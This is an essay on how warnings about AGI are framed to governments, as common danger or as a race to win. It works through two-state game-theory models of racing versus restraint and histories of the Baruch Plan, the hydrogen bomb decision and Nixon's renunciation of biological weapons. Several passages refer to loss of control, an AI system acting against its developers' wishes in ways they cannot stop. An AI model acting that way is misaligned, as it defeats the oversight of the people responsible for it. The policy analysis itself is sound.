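# Common danger or contest to be won: how warnings about AGI are put to governments, and what each message brings about

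## The two messages, and what each asks a government to believe

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Scientists, company heads and campaigners who want governments to take it seriously can describe it as a danger to every country, including the one that builds it, or as a contest that one country will win at the expense of the rest. Many of them do both. Governments can respond with restraint, by slowing, limiting or forgoing development, alone or by agreement. They can also race, by speeding up development and accepting more risk to be first. People disagree about which message leads to which response. Scientists and officials faced a similar choice of words over nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War.

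Definitions of AGI vary. RAND Europe (2025) defines it as systems that match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition, under which a system must be as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people across nearly all fields. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares the possible gap between it and us to the gap between humans and frogs.

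In the United States, "superintelligence" now has a second meaning. In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence". The order gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Some agencies were still saying "AI" in December (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). An American official who speaks of superintelligence may therefore mean any kind of AI, including an ordinary chatbot.

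### Danger, prize, or both

Framing is choosing which true or arguable features of a subject to put first in a message, and it does not require lying. A scientist may believe both that AGI could escape control and that it would give its owner enormous power, but in a ten-minute meeting with a minister, she still has to decide which to put first.

Shared-threat framing is the message that AGI endangers all states, including whichever builds it first. The best-known example is the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in May 2023. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes it: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds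 of researchers signed it, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind also signed. The statement names no rival or country. It also proposes no remedy, which is partly why people who were building the technology could sign it and carry on. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

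Strategic-prize framing is the message that AGI will give a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first, or ruin whoever comes second. Rendall and colleagues quote a short version from Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, had already recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued the case at length that year in his essay *Situational Awareness*.

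A government that acts on the prize message has to hold four beliefs, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out before arguing against racing. The first is that AGI is technically feasible soon. The second is that a state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. The third is that the nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and the fourth is that some rival is already racing or will. If all four are true and nothing can dissuade the rival, a state that holds back lets the rival decide its future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give two more arguments for racing. AGI that works as intended could cure diseases, so delay could mean more deaths. Safety researchers may also need very capable systems to study, in which case slowing AI would slow their work too.

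The shared-threat message instead requires a government to believe that loss of control, an AI system acting against its developers' wishes in ways they cannot stop, is a serious possibility, including for systems built in its own country. Restraint is then in the government's own interest, since a state has no reason to want a victory it would not survive. But the government must also believe that restraint would work and that it can carry it out, which psychologists call perceived efficacy. For states, much of this depends on verification, the ways in which one state can check that another is keeping an agreement. A minister who fully accepts the warning about extinction but sees no way to check on the other side is left afraid, with no action that seems likely to work.

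Hybrid framing combines the two messages, arguing that AGI is dangerous and that the right country or company must therefore lead. *AI power and British strategy* (2024), a report by the think tank Council on Geostrategy, called AI "so promising and so dangerous" and concluded that Britain and the West had to lead in it so that autocracies such as China would not gain a significant advantage. Several AI companies make the same kind of argument about themselves. The argument is appealing because, if someone is going to build AGI anyway, it is better for a careful developer to do it than a careless one. But the audience has to believe that the leader will use its lead to proceed cautiously and that the rival will not respond by speeding up.

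### Four audiences, one of them abroad

Any of these messages can reach leaders, their advisers, the public and the rival state, but these audiences do not all hear the same thing. Leaders seldom read the original argument and depend on what advisers make of it. The public hears slogans, and its mood affects what a leader can do. Officials may also say one thing in public and another in private. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites *Axios* journalists, who reported that President Biden's senior officials talked about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but in background conversations always returned to keeping China from getting there first.

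In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) wrote that American AI companies aimed their public warnings about China at security officials and regulators in Washington, but that China was listening too. If Chinese leaders accepted the premise that second place means permanent subjugation, she argued, they would logically try either to catch up or to stop everyone else's AI development. She grants that the companies had a reason to choose this message, because she thinks competition with China is essentially the only theme that still gets both American parties to commit public money.

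Warnings of common danger also reach foreign governments, which may suspect a rival of containment, that is, of calling for restraint to keep them behind.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) is an early statement of the idea that race talk is itself a hazard. Writing in November 2017, before large language models had made AGI a concern for governments, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race, including incentives to cut corners on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways of describing powerful AI that might encourage collaboration instead. They granted that the rhetoric partly reflected real shifts in strategy, such as China's announced ambitions. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, because a real race would also produce race talk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum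 later described how a state that races may convince its opponent that racing is the only protection, and so bring about the competition it feared. Contributors to a 2026 Cambridge essay collection likewise thought the framing's accuracy mattered less than its potential to become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

### A model with two states

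Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show which beliefs matter to a government's decision. In a simple model, two identical states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, catastrophe follows with probability p and each state loses D; otherwise the racer gains W and the other loses L. If both race, catastrophe follows with probability q; otherwise each has an even chance of winning.

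Suppose the rival holds back. Racing is then worth (1 − p)W − pD, and restraint is worth 0, so restraint is the better answer whenever

pD > (1 − p)W.

Now suppose the rival races. Restraint yields −(1 − p)L − pD, while racing yields (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD.

In every row of the table, D is 100 and mutual restraint is worth 0. The three payoff columns show what a state gets in the other situations.

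| W and L | p | q | It races, rival restrains | It restrains, rival races | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 4.5 | −14.5 | −8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | −12 | −28 | −25 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | −12 | −28 | −40 | Restraint always pays |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 4 | −44 | −25 | Prisoner's dilemma |

With the low probabilities at the top, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4.5 instead of 0 if the rival holds back, and −8 instead of −14.5 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get −8, though they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it at the research institute RAND in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects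 separately, and each gains by betraying the other.

If p rises to 0.20 and q to 0.25, a state is no longer tempted to race against a restrained rival, because it would lose 12 by doing so. But if its rival races, it still loses slightly less by racing (−25) than by holding back (−28). Each state therefore does best by matching the other, so mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. This is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together. Each will wait for the stag if he trusts the other to do the same, and will go after a rabbit if he does not.

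The switch between the two games comes at p = W/(W + D). *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* derives the same threshold from a very similar model. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, for example, a 10 percent chance of catastrophe is enough to change the game. The RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches an equivalent result: countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected reward for accelerating is larger than the shared harm from doing so, and in a coordination problem that they can solve if the harm is larger. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the competition for superintelligence a trust dilemma, because the assumptions that make racing attractive also make it extremely dangerous.

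Neither the forum post nor the RAND report's basic game has anything like the third row, where a state should hold back even from a rival that is racing. In both, a second racer adds nothing to the danger. With W equal to L, the condition for holding back is

(q − p)D > (1 − p)L,

so what counts is how much more dangerous the second racer makes things. This has a consequence for anyone drafting a warning. A government may become convinced that AGI is deadly whoever builds it, and still see no point in stopping alone, because the rival will bring the same danger about anyway. To hold back alone it must believe that its own haste makes matters worse.

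### What the messages change

Danger messages raise a government's estimates of p and q, and prize messages raise W and L. The last row of the table shows how the two can cancel out. The probabilities are those of the stag hunt, so the government believes that a lone racer has a one in five chance of causing a catastrophe. But W and L have risen from 10 to 30, so racing against a restrained rival is again worth 4 and the game is back to a prisoner's dilemma. When W is 10, restraint is the best response to a restrained rival only if the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 9 percent, and when W is 30, the threshold is 23 percent. A warning that AGI could overpower every army on earth may raise both sets of numbers, since some listeners will hear it as a description of a weapon.

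Hope of winning and fear of losing also have different effects. L does not appear in the condition for answering restraint with restraint, so fear of losing cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does raise how much a government must trust its rival before holding back is the better bet. In the second row, holding back is better if the government thinks its rival is at least 20 percent likely to hold back too. If L rises to 30 and W stays at 10, that threshold rises to about 49 percent.

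Trust also matters because both governments can be fully convinced of the danger and still race. Suppose each accepts the figures of the stag hunt but thinks the other still believes those in the top row. A rival with those beliefs will race whatever happens, so each government's best response is to race too. Each state ends at −25 because it misjudged what the other believed. This is why Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification and on common knowledge, where each side knows the risks and knows that the other knows them. If a private briefing persuades one president, the other government knows no more than before. A public warning at least reaches both, although a suspicious rival may doubt that the people issuing it are sincere.

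Campaigners for restraint can also argue that winning the race would bring smaller benefits, without changing their claims about the danger. In their payoff tables, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage may need a much longer lead than racers imagine, and because rivals can steal models or sabotage projects. They also lower the value of a mutual race, and with both changes racing is no longer the best choice in all circumstances.

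### A moratorium out of self-interest

A May 2026 paper by Roussel and colleagues is the fullest recent attempt to show that states could stop for selfish reasons. It models two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, which each choose to race or pause. A state that pauses may still reach superintelligence first, safely and more slowly. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Each state's choice depends on the size of the Frontrunner's lead, the winner's advantage, the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable, and above all how bad losing control would be relative to the value of a safe win.

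The model has four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both states race. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, each will pause if it expects the other to. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the Frontrunner pauses but the Laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A model with identical states cannot show this last outcome. For evenly matched states with a winner-take-all prize and little uncertainty, the formulas put the border between Preemption and Trust at a cost of about 1.6 times the value of a safe win, and the border between Trust and Safe Harmony at about 8.9 times. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these to roughly 0.8 and 2.2. Confidence that superintelligence can be built therefore favors racing, which is awkward for people who stress how close it is in order to get a government's attention.

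The paper concludes that a moratorium is not necessarily against a state's interest, and that the conditions for one may be closer than most people assume. The first claim follows from the model. The second depends on evidence that governments see losing control as increasingly harmful, and the paper's support for this is weaker. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and the founding of national AI safety institutes. None of these obliged a developer to slow down. Most also came before the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. The paper acknowledges that competition still dominates. Two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition.

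All these models treat a state as a single actor with one set of payoffs. Roussel and colleagues admit this difficulty, giving the example of an American party that must win a presidential election every four years and so may have good reasons to do what is bad for the country over twenty. Companies also have their own aims, and a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* says that the real race to AGI is mostly among firms headquartered in the United States. A leader's private stakes may differ too. One commenter under the LessWrong post observed that fast superintelligence could decide whether an aging decision-maker dies or lives more or less forever. Setting the payoff of mutual restraint at 0 is also a simplification, because it leaves out the cures and growth that both states would give up.

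The models also take beliefs as given, without explaining how a message produces them. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. A message can also fail to persuade. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. Researchers can test the effect of words with a survey experiment, which gives randomly chosen groups different texts and compares their answers. But such surveys mostly reach the public, and the estimates of p, q, W and L that matter are those of a few people in two capitals.

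## The Baruch Plan and the hydrogen bomb decision, 1946 to 1950

After Hiroshima, American scientists twice told their government that a weapon endangered everyone, including the country that owned it. In 1946 the government turned their ideas into an offer to the Soviet Union, but the two sides failed to agree. In 1949 the government's scientific advisers urged it not to develop the hydrogen bomb, which gets its energy from fusing light atoms and can be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. President Harry Truman decided to develop it anyway. Soviet documents that became available decades later show what the Soviet government, the other audience for these warnings, was doing at the time.

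### No secret and no defense

The campaign began among physicists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Ivan Oelrich writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Revisiting One World or None* (2007) that politicians in Washington at first wanted mainly to guard the "secret" of the bomb. The physicists replied that there was no secret, because any technically advanced country with enough resources could do what they had done. They also thought no defense could be good enough once a single aircraft could destroy a city. In 1946 their new federation published *One World or None*, a one-dollar paperback of essays by Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, J. Robert Oppenheimer and others. It sold 100,000 copies.

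*One World or None* was meant to frighten people. Time's 1946 review, *World War III Preview*, recommended it to "Americans who would like to die a natural death". The book warned that one bomb above Gramercy Park in Manhattan would kill 300,000 people, and that a saboteur could keep another under the counter of a candy store. In it, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years. The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949.

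This was almost purely shared-threat framing. Oelrich calls the absence of the Cold War the book's one great weakness: when it mentions Russia at all, it does so with respect and sometimes sympathy, never as a potential enemy. Einstein proposed a supranational army, and Leo Szilard wanted an international body of scientists to monitor arms. Neither proposal gave officials much guidance on what to do if Joseph Stalin cheated.

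Many officials did not believe the warning about the secret either. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written with AI in mind, found that most American policymakers expected to keep their monopoly for many years and to stay ahead after that. According to a Washington joke, the Russians could not deliver an atomic bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and America's to an automobile, and thought that the Soviets lacked good uranium.

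Some people who accepted the danger wanted to remove it by force. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who had written a chapter of *One World or None*, was among the Americans who favored using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, known as a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. He reasoned that a war between two nuclear powers would come sooner or later and would be far worse than an immediate one. The Quakers' *William Penn Lecture* of 1948 quoted the Dutch psychologist A. M. Meerloo's general objection to campaigns of this kind, that people react to fear "by readying themselves for defense and attack".

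### The plan and Baruch's changes

In January 1946 the State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to study international control. The committee passed the work to five consultants, including Oppenheimer and the group's chairman, David Lilienthal, who headed a public power company. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) started from the scientists' premises, which the American, British and Canadian leaders had already endorsed: there was no adequate defense against atomic weapons, and no nation could keep a monopoly on them. The consultants also argued from national interest that, because Americans were reluctant to start wars, a world in which everyone had the bomb would put them at a disadvantage against a country willing to strike by surprise.

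The consultants did not think that inspectors could police a simple ban. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Countries could still carry out safer research and run power stations. Inspectors would not have to judge the intentions of a dangerous plant's owner, because any such plant not run by the Authority would break the rules. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no government could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its soil, and a seizure would warn everyone else.

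The transition was harder to design. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan at the UN might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year out of five. The United States would therefore hand over its knowledge and plants in stages, ending with the knowledge of how to build the bomb. It did not have to stop making bombs when the Authority opened. In the transition chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants reassured Americans that if the plan broke down partway, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons." The government sold the report to the public for 20 cents, so Soviet diplomats could also read this reassurance.

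Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. In *The Baruch Plan*, his speech to the UN on 14 June 1946, Baruch (1946) offered "a choice between the quick and the dead". He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and wanted to stop the five permanent members of the UN Security Council from using their vetoes to block punishment. His reason was that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

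Baruch also turned the consultants' loose schedule into a condition. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working and the punishments were in place. He said no country would give up "winning weapons" unless it had more than words to reassure it. Earlier in the speech he had described the bomb as a threat to all humanity, so he had presented it to his listeners both as a common danger and as an advantage that one of them already held.

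The fight over the veto took a great deal of effort, though little depended on it. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Secretary of Commerce Henry Wallace saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the only real punishment would be war, which the other countries could wage with or without a vote. But Baruch had oversold the clause to the American public and could not easily drop it.

The order of the stages mattered more. Wallace observed that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources at the start. The United States could then decide whether to continue, having given up very little, and Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The survey could also identify targets for American bombers.

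### Gromyko's answer and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with the opposite sequence. His proposed treaty would have required countries to outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months (only the United States had any) and pass laws to punish violators within six, according to the 1946 press report *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

| | Consultants, March 1946 | Baruch, June 1946 | Gromyko, June 1946 |
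|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous plants | The Authority | The Authority | Individual states |
| Who mines and refines uranium | The Authority | Mostly private companies, under license and inspection | Individual states |
| When the US gives up its bombs | Late, on a schedule to be negotiated | After controls and punishments are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | Not settled | The UN, with no veto | Each state under its own laws, and the Security Council with the veto |

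Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the Soviets were bidding for moral leadership. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, he called Gromyko's proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and complained that it obscured the basic issue of inspection. Gromyko told a closed UN meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He argued that no inspection could guarantee peace and that only cooperation among nations could, the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* reported.

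Soviet officials saw the American plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly. *Pravda* asked why the United States would go on making bombs through most of the transition. The physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the United States to control any international authority in practice, because it and its allies dominated the UN. In October Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov condemned the plan before the General Assembly as an attempt to keep the monopoly, and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else". Some Chinese commentators now voice a similar suspicion that calls for restraint in AI are meant to contain China.

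In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from Stalin's papers showing that Stalin and Molotov took care over their public position. Skobel'tsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and then approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Holloway does not take this as a sign that Stalin wanted an agreement. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, and a reasonable-looking counter-offer would deny the Americans a propaganda victory.

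At the end of December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the proposals in the Security Council. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their weapons programs during the talks.

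### Whether other words could have worked

Historians disagree about how much of this was Baruch's fault. Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch designed the plan as an obvious propaganda ploy. Others think he wanted to protect his country if the Soviets cheated, or to avoid merely presenting somebody else's report. Oppenheimer and the other consultants seem to have believed that their version could succeed.

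Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed what the Soviets most wanted to hide. The United States had sent most of its army home and was relying on the bomb to protect Europe. Stalin was already committed to his own program. The changes that might have mattered were much larger than redrafting a speech. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculated that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Bohr had urged Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 to tell the Soviets about the project and start talks on control, before the United States had a monopoly to defend.

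Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." The first statement suggests that no offer could have worked. The second leaves open the possibility that Stalin was in a stag hunt without trust, and built the bomb because he was sure that the Americans would keep theirs. Nobody tested this by offering him a deal in which the United States gave up something important early.

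The evidence for Zaidi and Dafoe's view is still stronger, because neither government believed the scientists' message. American officials did not expect a serious arms race for years. According to the historians Zaidi and Dafoe cite, Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive effects or an arms race. We can therefore learn little from the episode about what two governments would do if both were convinced of a common danger.

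### The advisers' case against the superbomb

The first Soviet atomic test, in August 1949, ended the American monopoly years before most American planners expected. Some scientists and officials wanted an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers whether to make that effort. Oppenheimer chaired the group, and eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October.

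None of the committee's eight members would endorse a high-priority program to build the hydrogen bomb. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once designers had solved the problem of igniting it, they could make it as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. A bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry would devastate hundreds of square miles. It would therefore carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. In the same report, the members recommended studying how to produce more material for ordinary atomic bombs and working harder on atomic weapons for the battlefield, so they were not asking for general disarmament.

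They disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, signed an annex arguing that the country should never build the Super, whatever the Soviets did. They called it a possible "weapon of genocide" and thought that the dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. The six argued that an American program would not deter the Soviets from starting their own, and that if the Soviets ever used such a bomb, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be a comparably effective reply. They also thought the United States could set limits on total war "by example" if it held back.

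Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the other annex. They used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they wanted Truman to invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop it. They also explained how the United States could check compliance. Nobody could be confident that a hydrogen bomb worked without exploding one, and other countries could probably detect the explosion from outside. American aircraft had picked up debris from the Soviet atomic test only weeks before. This approach avoided the quarrel over inspectors that had helped to defeat the Baruch Plan. Fermi later testified that he had wanted "to outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

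All eight members wanted the government to declassify enough for a public statement. It did not, and the report stayed secret until 1974, so its warning about a danger to all mankind reached only a few dozen American officials.

### The case for building it, and Truman's decision

Supporters of the program thought the United States could decide whether to have the weapon but could not prevent it from being built. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pressed for it longest, had written to Fermi in October 1945 that if the bomb was possible, Americans could at most delay it by some years. He also argued that research would help negotiators by showing them the full extent of what they had to control, and the committee did not really answer this point.

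Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, wrote to Truman in November 1949 that a "government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the hydrogen bomb on moral grounds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, told the secretary of defense that the United States would be in an intolerable position if an enemy had the bomb and it did not. They expected other countries to see renouncing it as weakness, and thought it foolish to argue that one weapon was more immoral than another. Their argument was a defensive form of strategic-prize framing, one that emphasizes the danger of coming second. People could accept it without thinking the hydrogen bomb was safe or desirable.

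The Atomic Energy Commission told Truman, in a report printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, that it could not resolve the question alone. Truman referred it to Secretary of State Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal, who now chaired the commission. Acheson had helped produce the 1946 plan, but he told an aide that he could not see how to persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example".

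The three men went to see Truman on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his misgivings, but Truman cut him off. R. Gordon Arneson, Acheson's adviser on atomic matters, later recounted that Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" They all nodded. Truman said that in that case the United States had no choice. The meeting lasted seven minutes, and Truman announced the decision the same day.

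Truman had asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. Fermi and Rabi had wanted to find out whether they would agree not to build one. No one at the meeting knew, because the US government had never asked the Soviets.

### What the Soviets were doing

The Soviet hydrogen bomb program was already under way. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the weapons physicist German Goncharov traces it to 1945, when spies sent the first details of American ideas. A small theory group began work in Moscow in June 1946. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed description of an American design. Stalin had a translation within weeks. On 10 June the government ordered its weapons laboratory to investigate the hydrogen bomb and gave a Moscow physics institute 48 hours to set up a second theory group, which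 included the 27-year-old Andrei Sakharov. By January 1949, nine months before the American advisers met, Sakharov had written up a new design.

The American effort in these years was small and mostly theoretical. The United States was already holding back in practice, although it had not announced this as a policy. Soviet leaders had excellent spies but still concluded that it was racing. They took Fuchs's material as proof of an intensive program, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*.

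Sakharov, who became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize, wrote in his memoirs that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin and his secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria, from developing a hydrogen bomb. He thought they would have seen any American move to abandon or suspend its own bomb as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness. In either case they would have pressed on, to avoid the trap or to exploit the mistake. Sakharov was not present when Stalin made his decisions and was writing many years later, but the reaction to Fuchs's papers fits his account well.

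Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought that the advisers had been right even if Sakharov's description of Stalin was accurate. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), he considered what would have happened if the United States had waited while the Soviets kept to their actual schedule. In November 1952 the Americans tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, more than 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet device of August 1953 yielded about 400 kilotons, so the United States would not have been behind. York believed that if it had started its own program then, it could have had a full hydrogen bomb at about the same time as the Soviets.

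The Soviet Union did not test a hydrogen bomb that matched the American design until 1955, three years after the first American test. Defenders of Truman's decision often reply that the gap was only ten months, but they are counting a Soviet device tested in 1953. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, rejects that comparison because the device was in effect a large boosted fission bomb. York's own argument is weak where he assumes that American scientists could catch up quickly. Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951 while pursuing the program that Truman had ordered, and without that program they might have found it later.

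The Soviet timetable also gives York some support. The Soviet government's 1948 orders were for research. On 26 February 1950, less than four weeks after Truman's announcement, it ordered its scientists to build Sakharov's bomb and produce the tritium it needed. Soviet scientists already had a promising design, so the dates do not prove that Truman's decision caused the Soviet one, but they do show that the Soviet Union had not fully committed itself to building the weapon in January 1950.

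McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, made a more modest criticism in his 1982 essay *The Missed Chance to Stop the H-Bomb*. He objected that the American government had never seriously studied a ban, although the United States would have been able to detect violations of a test ban without inspectors on Soviet soil. He did not claim that Stalin would have agreed to one. Bundy had been secretary to a panel of State Department consultants that included Oppenheimer. Some of its members wanted to postpone the first American test in 1952 and propose a test ban. The test went ahead on 1 November. Stalin died four months later, so if the United States had waited even until the spring, a different Soviet leadership from the one Sakharov was describing would have answered the proposal.

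## Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons

In 1949 President Truman's scientific advisers asked him to set an example by giving up the hydrogen bomb, but he went ahead with developing it. In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons, which use living organisms to spread disease among people, animals or crops. No treaty required him to. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned countries from using such weapons in war but not from owning them, and the United States had never ratified it. Nixon asked the Soviet Union for nothing in return.

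### Dead sheep and tear gas

The protests that led to the decision were mostly about chemical weapons. In March 1968 an aircraft sprayed nerve agent in a test at Dugway Proving Ground, an Army range in Utah, and thousands of sheep died on nearby land. In July 1969 nerve gas leaked at an American base on the island of Okinawa. American troops in Vietnam were using tear gas and herbicides, and many governments thought using tear gas there broke the Geneva Protocol. Members of Congress, led by Representative Richard McCarthy of New York, demanded to know what else the Army was making. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a report officials wrote for the president, listed the controversies, starting with incidents in testing, transport, disposal and overseas storage, followed by tear gas.

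Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review, according to the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the declassified papers. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, supported him. The order went out on 28 May 1969 as the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59). It required the State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA, the arms control agency and the president's science adviser to study the threat, the existing programs and the alternatives. Nixon later said, in a statement printed in the Public Papers of the Presidents, that this was the first such review in more than 15 years.

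Laird also told his staff to stop using the abbreviation "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped two programs together. He wanted to keep chemical weapons as a deterrent, and he thought that people who hated germ warfare would turn against nerve gas too if the government kept discussing both at once.

### A weapon with no clear use

In October the National Security Council staff summarized the agencies' findings. A small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles. Its effects were hard to predict, and nobody could be confident of confining them even to a large target area. It was also cheap and within the reach of almost any industrial country. But the staff found "no clearly defined military utility" in lethal biological weapons. In an all-out war they would probably add nothing to what nuclear weapons had already done. They were also bad for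 retaliation, because a country would take time to notice it had been attacked, and after it struck back the enemy would take more time to fall ill. Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, estimated each delay at about two weeks.

The agencies considered four options, ranging from a full arsenal to research for defense only. Every agency preferred defensive research except the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to keep everything.

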